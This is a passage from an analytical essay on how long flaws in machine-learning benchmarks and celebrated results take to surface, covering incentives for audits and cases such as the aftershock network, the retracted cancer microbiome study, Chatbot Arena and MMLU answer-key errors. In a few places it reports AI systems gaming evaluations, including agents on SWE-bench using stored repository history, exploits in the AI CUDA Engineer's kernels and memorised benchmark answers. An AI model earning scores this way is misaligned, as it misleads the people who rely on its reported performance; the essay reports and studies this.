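| CheXNet | November 2017 | September 2019 | 22 months | Radiologist and colleagues | Relabelled test images | Public images and a copy of the system |
| Recognising objects from EEG | Mid-2017 | December 2018 | About 18 months | Specialists in the same field | Reanalysed and repeated the experiment | Published recordings and a laboratory |
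| Soofi S | 13 July 2026 | By 24 July 2026 | At most 11 days | Outside readers | Read the training data | The training data |
| IQuest-Coder | 1 January 2026 | January 2026 | Days | Outside readers | Read transcripts | Published transcripts |
| AI CUDA Engineer | 20 February 2025 | By 24 February 2025 | At most 4 days | Twitter user | Tested the kernels | Published kernels |
| Reflection 70B | 5 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 2 days | Testing firm | Ran the test again | Access to the model |
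| Story Cloze winner | Early 2017 | Same time | None | The winning team | Hid the story | The dataset |
| BERT on the argument test | 2019 | Same time | None | The researchers who set the record | Hid the claim and reason | The dataset |

Six of the delays are under two weeks, and the other seven are about a year and a half or longer. This gap is partly due to which cases the table includes. Clever Hans would fall in it, at five months, as would the Covid-19 detectors of 2020, whose flaws researchers exposed within months but which have no single announcement date.

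### Who the finders were

In two of the thirteen cases, the people who set a record published its flaw along with it. In the other eleven, someone other than the system's builders first demonstrated the flaw publicly. Makers of the benchmark helped expose the flaw in only one case, SNLI.

Specialists made three of the seven slow discoveries, and they usually brought knowledge that the builders lacked or had not applied. Direct rivals are rarer than one might expect. The Meta researcher who reported the SWE-bench loophole works for a company that also builds models, but the fault he reported was in the test and affected everyone who used it. The clearest rivals, who are not in the table, are the chemists who found near-copies of test cases in a drug-design database and had a competing system.

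Most of the people who found flaws quickly were reading or testing things online. They were faster partly because a post on X takes minutes to publish, while a paper with controlled experiments takes months. For CheXNet, Luke Oakden-Rayner's blog post came after 34 days and the measurements came after 22 months.

The people who found flaws quickly also had easier questions to answer. Anyone can measure whether a model gets the score its maker reports, or look up whether a file contains the test questions. Asking whether a system recognises a collapsed lung or the tube used to treat it is harder, because someone first has to think that the system might be relying on the tube.

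People can use an implausible score to decide where to look, as they did with Reflection 70B and IQuest-Coder. Soofi S is the exception among the flaws found quickly, since its GPQA score looked normal and people found the leak by reading the data.

### Did openness make discovery faster?

All thirteen flaws were discovered through something outsiders could obtain. In the four cases with a short delay, they could obtain it within days of the announcement. This fits Flores-Herr's argument, but the table can't prove it because it includes no closed systems for comparison. If a company publishes neither its training data nor its transcripts, a flaw like the one in Soofi S may never be discovered, and so never appear in the table.

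Openness is clearly not enough by itself. Anyone could download GTZAN, SNLI and the PASCAL pictures for years before somebody published their faults.

How easy the public material is to read also matters. Members of the SWE-bench team said on Hacker News that people had to download the transcripts from cloud storage, and that the team was building a website where anyone could browse and search them. They hoped to get "even more eyes" on the runs.

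### When to start the clock

The flaw in the horse classifier was found nine years after the pictures were released in 2007, and six years after the improved Fisher vector method appeared in 2010. Arguably there was no delay, since Lapuschkin and colleagues trained the classifier they examined. Six years seems the fairest figure, because people had used this type of system for that long without knowing about the tag.

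The delay for SWE-bench is harder to measure. The benchmark was vulnerable for 23 months before the report, because the stored history had been there since October 2023. But nobody could have caught an agent using that history until one did. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the models caught, came out in May 2025, so this winner's scores stood unchallenged for only four months.

The end date can be just as debatable, since a student project had already found SNLI's flaw in 2016.

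The median delay depends heavily on these choices. It is about 18 months with the dates in the table, but 34 days if SNLI's delay is measured to the student project, CheXNet's to the blog post and SWE-bench's from Claude 4 Sonnet. The first median follows the definitions more closely, because the blog post raised a suspicion but didn't demonstrate a flaw. Still, a median that changes this much isn't worth quoting without its dates.

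### The flaws that nobody has found yet

The flaws in all four results in the table from 2024 or later took less than two weeks to find, while most of the older ones took years. But the table was made in 2026, so it can't include a flaw in a 2025 result that will take six years to find. The shorter delays therefore don't establish that the field has become much faster at catching flaws.

A simple model shows how large this effect is. Suppose that every undiscovered flaw has the same chance of being found each year, so that delays follow an exponential distribution, and that the true average delay is *m* years. Looking only at flaws found within the first *c* years, the average delay is

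*m* − *c* / (e^(*c*/*m*) − 1).

With *m* = 6 and *c* = 3, this gives 6 − 3/0.649 ≈ 1.4 years. The figures below are for other periods, with the same true average of six years.

| Years since the announcement | Share of flaws found so far | Average delay of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 81% | 3.7 years |
| 20 | 96% | 5.3 years |

After three years, then, 61% of the flaws would still be missing, and the rest would suggest that discovery takes less than a quarter of its real average time. Nor could anyone work backwards from the 1.4 years with much confidence. If the true average were 20 years, the flaws found in the first three would have an average delay of about 1.5 years, almost the same. (Real delays need not follow this distribution, but any cut-off at three years removes every delay longer than three years.)

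The older cases are biased the other way, toward long delays. They tend to survive in the literature because the result was influential for a long time before somebody overturned it. A false claim from 2005 that collapsed within a week has probably left little trace, while Reflection 70B is recent enough for people to remember. Together with the bias toward short delays in recent cases, this makes discovery seem to be speeding up.

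Other discoveries never become public. A commenter in the same Hacker News discussion recalled a team at a former workplace that had advertised almost perfect predictions. Colleagues "relatively quickly" noticed that the test data came straight from the training data, but by then the claim was hard to retract. Such cases don't appear in tables because, like this anonymous story, nobody can check them.

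The thirteen cases are also a hand-picked sample, chosen because they are well documented and, for several, because they make good stories. They can't show the average delay, whether it is falling, or what share of flaws outsiders find.

Whether or not these cases are typical, they show that a flaw can go unreported for years in public data that many people use, even when an easy check would reveal it. They also show that outsiders without the builders' resources can find serious flaws, sometimes within days.

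No one appears to have systematically studied how long flaws in machine learning take to find. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's list of papers affected by leakage is much larger than this table, but it counts papers and fields, not the time each error took to find. To measure the delay properly, researchers would need to choose the winners before anyone knew which were flawed, for example by taking the top system from every major contest in one year. They would then have to audit each system at set intervals and keep those with no known flaw in the count, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Even then, a system might pass every audit because it was sound or because the auditors hadn't thought of the right cue.

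## Why few people audit a winner

Some of the checks that exposed these flaws took very little effort. Anyone with the SNLI data can train a classifier on the hypotheses alone in under five minutes, yet the dataset was public for more than two years before a paper first reported the result. One reason is that few people thought to try it. Audits also take time that researchers could spend on better-rewarded work, and many of the people closest to a winner would lose more than they gained by finding a flaw.

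### What an audit is worth to the person doing it

Let *p* be the chance that an audit finds a flaw, *C* the credit for finding one, *K* the cost of the audit, and *V* the value of the paper the researcher could have written instead. The audit pays, for that researcher, when

*pC* > *K* + *V*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an ordinary paper is worth 8 points to a researcher's career and exposing a famous winner is worth 30. The audit takes as long as the ordinary paper and also uses computing time and goodwill worth 2 points, so the researcher gives up 10 points to do it. If the chance of finding a flaw is 15%, the expected credit is 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 points, so the researcher writes the ordinary paper. The audit is the better choice only if the chance of finding a flaw is above 10/30, or one in three.

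Suppose that 100 other groups would each waste 2 points of work by building on the flawed winner. Exposing the flaw saves them 200 points, so the expected saving is 0.15 × 200 = 30, three times the work the audit takes. The auditor receives none of this saving, so it doesn't appear in the inequality. With these numbers, the other groups' savings would justify auditing any winner with more than a 5% chance of a flaw, but a researcher guided by credit would check only those above 33%.

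In the inequality, an audit also earns nothing if it finds no flaw, although other researchers would like to know that a winner is sound. If a clean result earned 5 points, the audit would break even when 30*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 10, which lowers the required chance of a flaw from 33% to 20%.

Nobody calculates like this, and some people audit out of curiosity or annoyance, but the calculation fits some of the quick discoveries. Reflection 70B's score on a test with a faulty answer key made a flaw seem likely, and rerunning a public model and posting the result takes far less time than writing a paper.

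### Who gains and who loses

The winning team can audit its result most easily, since it already has the system and the data, but finding a flaw would mean losing the win. The Story Cloze winners and Niven and Kao avoided this problem because the flaw gave them a second, more interesting result to publish. A second result would not make up for the loss if a product launch or a grant depended on the score. A team in that position still has a reason to check before the announcement, when a flaw would only cause a delay. Sakana caught one of its system's exploits that way but missed another.

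Rivals have the clearest motive to audit a winner, because they move up if the winner is discredited. But they have often trained on the same data, and their systems may use the same cue as the winner, as all three high-scoring systems tested on SNLI's "hard" items seem to have done. Exposing the cue would then discredit the rival's own score too. Beating the winner by a point is safer, and reviewers are used to rewarding that kind of result.

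Benchmark makers know how they built the test, so they are well placed to guess where it might go wrong. But a serious flaw threatens the benchmark's reputation, though repairing it can lead to another paper, as it did for the Story Cloze Test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* links poor documentation of benchmarks to the low status of dataset work in a field that favours building models, citing a 2021 interview study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, among others. Checking an old dataset for faults probably brings even less recognition than making a new one.

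Reviewers could prevent the most harm, because they see a paper before anyone has built on it. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that machine-learning conferences should publish more refutations, describes reviewers as unpaid volunteers or as authors who must review in return for submitting their own work. They have a few weeks to do it. The best reviewers may get free registration, and the worst may have their own papers rejected, though conferences seldom enforce this penalty. NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, ten times as many as it did less than a decade earlier. Zech and colleagues needed X-rays from three sources to expose the hospital cue, and no unpaid reviewer could gather those in a few weeks.

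AI companies can afford audits, but they have more reason to check a benchmark that underrates their models than one that makes them look good. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A company that has spent that much on a high score is unlikely to pay for a study that might discredit it.

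Buyers bear the loss when a winner fails in use, but a hospital mainly wants to know whether an X-ray system works on its own patients, and it can test that without finding out why the system won. Publishing the answer would help other hospitals and might annoy the supplier. Because each hospital bears only its own losses, a thorough audit may cost any one of them more than it saves, even if it would save all of them together far more than it costs.

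### How much credit a critique earns

Nobody has good measurements of *C*. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. In one of their examples, a 2024 paper presented a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, as better than the usual one. Another researcher found that the comparison used a badly set up version of the usual one. He said publicly that the research community would not value a paper about this, and he documented the problem only on Twitter.

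Another researcher submitted a critique to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites studies checking earlier results, and still had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that reviewers who don't care about the original work see little point in correcting it. Occasionally a reviewer opposes the critique because they have ties to the original work.

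They also report that one published critique of a well-known paper has 2% as many citations as the paper itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 2% of a famous paper's citations may be a respectable number. It would be fairer to compare the critique's citations with those of other papers that took about as much work.

Audits do sometimes earn credit, though. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers in deep reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and found that many of the claimed improvements were not real. Their paper won an award. Perhaps correcting a single result earns little credit compared with critiquing a whole field, which would leave most individual winners unchecked.

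A critic can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention critics who wrote a refutation of a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. An auditor therefore has to check the audit at least as carefully as the winner checked the original result, which adds to *K*.

As a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues propose a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Reviewers would judge whether a submission was rigorous, addressed something central to the original paper, helped to correct the record and mattered to the field. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticised. To the objection that the track would attract nit-picking and personal attacks, Schaeffer and colleagues answer that these standards should keep both out.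 Several of them have written refutations, and they released one with the proposal as a sample submission, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in the outcome.

In the model, the track would raise *C*. It would do less for auditors who find a winner sound, because reviewers would favour submissions that change what the field believes.

NeurIPS published the proposal among its position papers in 2025 and made two related changes for its 2026 conference. First, it broadened its datasets and benchmarks track and renamed it "Evaluations & Datasets". NeurIPS now explicitly welcomes audits, critiques of existing benchmarks and negative results in this track, and a submission need not "beat a baseline". Accepted papers appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, so they should earn about as much credit as other papers published there.

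Second, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small exercise in repeating published results, became an official NeurIPS track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such work. The track accepts successful replications as well as failed ones, so researchers can get credit even when they find no flaw. But NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets narrow conditions. TMLR must accept a paper first, and the paper must concern work published in leading conferences or journals since 2025. Papers in the track also do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. Ten of the thirteen results in the earlier table predate 2025, and the other three first appeared as announcements by companies or a consortium.

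Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a link between each critique and its target, and a special role for the original authors, but neither call for papers includes either.

AI agents are making some checks much easier. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face organised a challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, another leading conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people using coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Money can't have been the main attraction, since the prizes totalled $4,000, less than 60 cents for each of the 6,816 reports, though some participants also received free computing.

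These checks mostly tested whether a claim could be repeated, but a repeatable score can still come from an unintended cue. For example, the Fisher vector classifier would score about 80 on the PASCAL horses every time. The checks also need checking, because separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers.

### The aftershock paper

A critic from another field may find it even harder to be taken seriously. In 2018 *Nature* published a neural network that predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Phoebe DeVries, a seismologist at Harvard, and colleagues at Harvard and Google divided the ground around 199 earthquakes into cells and calculated how each earthquake changed the stress in every cell. The network then predicted which cells would have at least one aftershock. Its AUC, the measure used earlier for chest X-ray systems, was 0.849. A standard measure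 of stress, the Coulomb failure stress change, scored 0.583. Newspapers covered the result, and the release notes for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, cited it.

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, distrusted the methods and reran the analysis. Shah (2019) reports in *Stand Up for Best Practices* that the network did much better on the test data than on the training data, which is unusual. He concluded that information had leaked between the two and that the network was needlessly complicated. He emailed DeVries, whom he had corresponded with before, and got no answer. His coworkers advised him to tweet about it and move on, but he spent six months writing up his findings and sending them to *Nature*.

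In January 2019 the journal declined to correct the paper. According to Shah, it reasoned that the team wanted insight into the natural world and was concerned "not with details of the algorithm design". DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade were blunter in a letter quoted in Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), which said that they were earthquake scientists who had achieved their goal and that their critics had not. Shah published his account on a blog in June.

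In October, *Nature* did publish a critique. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, had replaced the network with simple logistic regression and needed only two adjustable parameters. The original network had 12 inputs and six layers of 50 units. Each unit has one parameter for every input it receives and one more of its own, so with a single output unit the total is

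13 × 50 + 5 × (51 × 50) + 51 = 13,451.

The simple model used the distance from the fault rupture and the average distance the fault had slipped, and it scored 0.86.

Meade replied that the critique was nothing new, because the closeness of a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". He had a point, since the original abstract, reproduced by Harvard FAS Research Computing, states that each of three simple measures of stress explained more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. Meade and his coauthors had therefore already told readers that they could do without most of the network.

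But the new model did not use stress. Seismologists had long known that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture, and the network may have learned little more than that. The large gap between the network and the standard stress measure may also be partly due to a weak comparison. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suspects that the standard measure would score about 0.85 if calculated under a different assumption about the stress the earthquake releases, though he calls this speculation.

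The two-parameter model also casts doubt on how much Shah's leak mattered. It scored slightly higher than the network on the same test, though it is too simple to memorise thousands of cells. If memorised cells had produced the network's high score, the simple model should have scored lower. Shah also found that the network's test score was far above its training score, whereas leakage would normally only bring the test score up towards the training score. The gap may mean that the test earthquakes were easier to predict.

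Shah's six months of work led to a refusal, a harsh letter and a blog post. Arnaud Mignan, who studies earthquakes, first read the paper in late 2018, and he and Marco Broccardo published a conference paper as well as the comment in *Nature*. They offered a working alternative, while Shah mainly objected to the method. The journal may have treated them differently for that reason, or because the two submissions differed in quality, but we can't tell which from a single case.

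### Getting access

Shah and Mignan could rerun the aftershock study because its data and code were online. Examining a company's closed model usually means using the company's own service and accepting its terms. A tester who breaks those terms, even with good intentions, risks losing the account or facing legal action, and this risk adds to *K*. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed legal "safe harbours" for people who test AI systems in good faith, like the protection some software companies offer to people who report security holes. Most of the auditors in the earlier table avoided the problem by working with public data, public transcripts or models they could download.

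Outsiders may also be unable to see how a leaderboard works. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It is not strictly a benchmark, because it has no fixed set of tasks, but companies cite its ranking as they would a benchmark result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

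The study began with a competitor's complaint. It was led by researchers at Cohere, which had entered several models in the Arena. In October 2024, one of those models seemed to appear in fewer contests than other companies' closed models. When the team asked the operators about this in November, it learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model. A company could then release the version with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished. To measure this advantage, the researchers later collected contests from the site and entered private versions of their own. They counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the month before it released Llama 4.

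The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Point in dispute | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | An unstated policy favoured a few companies | A policy public since March 2024 let any company test, within capacity |
| Gain from choosing the best of many versions | Over 100 points in a simulation, by LMArena's account | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes |
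| Share going to open models | 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open ones | 40.9% for all open models |
| Gain from training on Arena data | Up to 112% | Measured on a separate test that a language model grades |

The third disagreement is mostly about definitions. The study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. On the fourth, LMArena is right that a gain on a separate 500-question test doesn't show how far a model would rise in the Arena, though Singh and colleagues did name that test in their summary.

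The gain from choosing the best version can be estimated. On the Arena's scale, a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win a share of the votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For evenly matched models, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of the vote. After 3,000 votes, chance typically shifts a model's measured share by 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions would, on average, be overrated by about 2.25 times that much, or 14 points, which is close to LMArena's figure. After only 500 votes, it would be overrated by 35 points on average. Luck alone therefore gives a modest advantage when there are plenty of votes, and that advantage fades as new votes arrive after the release.

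Real versions also differ in quality, and LMArena argues that helping a company find its best one is useful. But a company with 27 tries is more likely to find a version that suits the Arena's voters than a company with one try. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply, on Twitter, did not address the incentive to submit many versions and hide the losing scores.

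LMArena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of these were the versions the researchers had entered for their experiment. LMArena promised to state that every company may test several versions, and to label retired models. If a company has tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had disappeared without notice, while the official list of retired models had 47.

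NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025, so this audit did earn academic credit. Several of its authors had done similar work before. Noah Smith had helped expose the flaws in SNLI and the Story Cloze Test, and Sayash Kapoor keeps the list of papers affected by leakage. Sanmi Koyejo also co-wrote the proposal for a refutations track. The same people seem to do audits repeatedly, perhaps because each audit makes the next one easier.

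### What rivals choose to examine

Cohere's study shows that competitors do sometimes audit. OpenAI and Cursor also audited coding benchmarks on which they compete, and each chose to examine something different.

A benchmark can misjudge a repair in two ways. It can reject a good one or accept one that the system did not earn. If a system passes *P* of *N* tasks, with *a* unearned passes and *r* unfair failures, its corrected score is

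(*P* − *a* + *r*) / *N*.

In an invented case, a system passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 60 of the passes are unearned and 60 of the failures are unfair. An auditor who examines only the failures will report a true score of 92%, and one who examines only the passes will report 68%. Both could count accurately, yet the original score of 80% was right because the two kinds of error cancel out.

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. This made sense for explaining why models still failed, and it could reveal tests that reject correct repairs. But the sample was poorly suited to finding lenient tests or leaked answers, because o3 would tend to solve tasks with those flaws reliably. A company also benefits when an audit attributes its model's failures to the test.

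OpenAI partly made up for this by questioning three models, including one of its own, about memorised answers. That check covered every task, but it could detect only what a model would reveal in conversation. OpenAI's second audit, of SWE-bench Pro, started from all 731 tasks and found faults in both directions. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the company announced the results as it released GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model. OpenAI was auditing a test that would also be used to judge its own models, though that doesn't make the audit wrong.

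Cursor had an AI auditor read the transcripts to look for unearned passes. The auditor could detect fixes copied from the web or the project's history, but not fixes the model remembered from training, because remembering leaves no search in the transcript. The auditor also did not check whether the benchmark had rejected a correct fix.

Cursor sells a model that competes with the ones it audited, but the results did not simply favour its own product. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's Composer 2.5 lost more points under strict conditions than the other models Jain reports, and he says Cursor does not treat the model's ordinary score there as reliable. Cursor's interest is easier to see in its recommendations. Jain prefers tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench, and OpenAI gives its own GDPval, whose tasks experts write privately, as a good example. Private tasks are harder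 to leak but also harder for outsiders to audit, and outsiders examining public material found most of the flaws described so far.

The faults that OpenAI and Cursor found are still real. A test that requires an unmentioned function name is unfair whoever points it out. But using either audit to correct a score is a problem, because an auditor with an interest in the result can leave out half of the errors without saying anything false. A random sample of both passes and failures, chosen before anyone knows what it contains, would avoid this. So would examining everything, as Scale AI and its partner did when they repaired SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had just told people to stop using Scale AI's benchmark, which gave the company its own reason to do the work.

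## What happens after a flaw is published

After a flaw in a benchmark is published, its makers may repair the benchmark, as they did with the Story Cloze Test. Users may also replace it, as OpenAI did when it switched from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, which it later abandoned too. A journal may retract the paper that announced the result. Often only some of this happens, or none of it, and people keep using the old scores.

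### A cancer test that worked on zeros

In March 2020, *Nature* published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, from a group that included Rob Knight of the University of California San Diego. The researchers searched genetic data from 33 types of cancer for traces of bacteria and viruses, and trained classifiers to tell the cancers apart by their microbes. Most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. For 20 types, the group also identified the cancer from microbial DNA in patients' blood, which suggested that a blood test might be possible. The study was central to the founding of the start-up Micronoma.

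But some of the microbes made no sense. The classifier for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, gave the most weight to *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues went back to the data to find out why. One of them, Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, had helped create Kraken, the program the *Nature* team used to identify microbes. The group found two errors, either of which was enough to invalidate the result.

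The first error turned human DNA into bacteria:

1. A sequencing machine reads the DNA in a tumour sample as millions of short fragments, nearly all of them human. The *Nature* team kept the fragments that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome.
2. That software misses many human fragments. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues rechecked, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million per sample had slipped through.
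3. The team compared these leftovers with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes, which did not include the human genome. Many draft genomes of bacteria contain stretches of human DNA by mistake.
4. Human fragments matched those stretches, and Kraken counted them as bacteria.

In one bladder tumour, the original study had counted 327,985 fragments of *Streptococcus*. The reanalysis found one.

The second error is closer to the unintended cues in earlier cases. Samples processed in different ways can differ for reasons unrelated to the disease, much as X-rays differ between hospitals. The *Nature* team adjusted, or normalised, the counts to remove these differences, but the adjustment created a new cue because it encoded the type of cancer in the numbers.

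Normalisation made the shrimp virus look like a marker for adrenocortical carcinoma, although 17,624 of the 17,625 samples contained no trace of it and the other contained only two fragments. In the normalised data, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other 17,546 samples had a value that low. A rule that diagnosed adrenocortical carcinoma at or below this number would find 90% of the cases and wrongly flag 0.4% of the other samples.

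To test the extent of the problem, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, so no classifier could learn anything from the counts. They then filled the table with the normalised values and ran the original team's code. This was an extreme partial-input baseline, because they had removed all of the real input. The typical classifier recognised 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the published ones.

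They could not tell exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but suspected it had used information about each sample's cancer type. In a comment below Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), Aaron Thomason offered another clue. He wrote that the original code had marked 191 microbes for removal because they carried too little information, but that 58 of them, including the shrimp virus, had stayed in.

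Gihawi and colleagues posted their reanalysis on 31 July 2023, more than three years after the *Nature* paper. In February 2024 the original team argued in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* that updated methods confirmed their conclusion. *Nature* had experts review both sides and retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024, almost 11 months after the reanalysis. All the authors agreed to the retraction, but Knight maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. Some tumours may well have distinctive microbes, but the 2020 classifiers are not evidence of this, because they could work just as well if no tumour had them.

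### The papers built on the paper

By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the study 610 times, and more than a dozen groups had downloaded its data for their own research. A journal can retract only what it has published, so each of those studies needed a separate decision.

In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin report that they repeated their 2022 study, which had predicted patients' survival from the flawed data. They could not reproduce their results with an updated method, so they retracted the paper. Another journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer with the shrimp virus, while the researchers redid their analysis.

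The critics also published corrected counts for 5,734 samples in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, giving researchers better data for studying the question. But the dispute has outlasted the paper. A related dataset on fungi in tumours was made using some of the same methods, and its makers argue they have addressed the objections, according to *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*.

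### Benchmarks that outlive their faults

Benchmarks have no equivalent of a retraction. Researchers still use the GTZAN music collection, although Bob Sturm's catalogue of its faults has been public since 2012. In *The GTZAN dataset*, Sturm (2013) counted at least 100 published works that had used it. Most of those works must have come before the catalogue, so the count measures the dataset's popularity rather than how many people ignored his warning.

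The documented faults in Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects released in 2020, are mainly labelling errors, not cues that reward a shortcut. Mislabelled answers are about the easiest flaw to correct, so if even those corrections spread slowly, corrections to harder flaws probably do too.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions in each subject. More than 9% of the checked questions had errors. After weighting by subject size, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. One virology question has an answer key that lists sending the American army to West Africa as the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. One formal logic question marks (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* as correct but the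 equivalent *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C* as wrong.

The team released the checked questions as MMLU-Redux, with the errors marked, but many people kept using the original. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models honestly report their reasoning, used 300 questions from the original MMLU without removing faulty ones, and noted that about 6.7% of the answers were wrong. The errors did limited harm because the study wasn't mainly about accuracy. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found a question about which "biotic" (living) factor could affect a population's growth. The answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, although the choices include "Sudden reduction in the animal food resource".

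On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint on using models to find wrong answer keys. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The researchers settled 63 of these disputes and found the key wrong in all of them. The models were right in 61 of the 63. In the other two, the experts preferred a different choice or found none fully correct.

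MMLU-Redux had corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys two and a half years earlier, and the other 29 were new. The method missed 51 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected in this set, because they did not provoke unanimous disagreement. Adding the 29 new errors to those 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. That is lower than 6.49% partly because it excludes questions that are merely unclear or have several right answers.

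Replacing MMLU with a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, did not get rid of the problem. MMLU-Pro expanded many questions from four choices to ten by having a language model write more wrong answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some of these were defensible. The original key to one virology question was "Induces apoptosis via caspases", where apoptosis is a form of orderly cell death. The expanded version added a choice in which the cell explodes through rapid replication. Textbooks disagree about which is right, but this was not apparent in the original question because its four choices included only one of the two answers.

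### Scores with a footnote

In April 2026, two companies launched models with scores on a benchmark they knew had a flaw. In a footnote to *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic disclosed that its checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for signs of memorisation, and said that the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. A week or so later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, against 64.3% for Opus 4.7, with an asterisk. The note reads "labs have noted evidence of memorization", as quoted by Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

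These notes are better than silence, but neither lets a reader correct the score. ddxgz points out in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic published neither the flagged problems nor the score without them. OpenAI did not state in its note whether GPT-5.5 itself had memorised anything.

An invented example shows how much the Anthropic footnote leaves open. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and 64.3% of them is 470. Suppose the checks flagged 150 tasks and the model solved all of them. On the rest, it would score

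(470 − 150) / (731 − 150) = 55.1%.

If Opus 4.6 lost about as much, the lead over it would hold as the footnote claims, even though both scores were about nine points too high. The footnote compares only Anthropic's own models, so it doesn't show whether the lead over GPT-5.5 would also hold.

In June, SWE-bench Pro was still prominent in launch coverage. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on it. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July.

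### Reasons to keep a flawed benchmark, and reasons not to

The main reason to keep using an old benchmark is that older models already have scores on it. A company can show progress only by giving the new model the same test as the previous one. Rerunning older models on a corrected version costs money, and it becomes impossible once a company has switched those models off.

The errors may also leave the models' ranking unchanged, as fresh test sets often do. In *From Small to Large*, the study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys without seeing how other models had answered, and 125 questions were flagged. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points but kept the twelve models in the same order, except that two tied DeepSeek models moved slightly apart.

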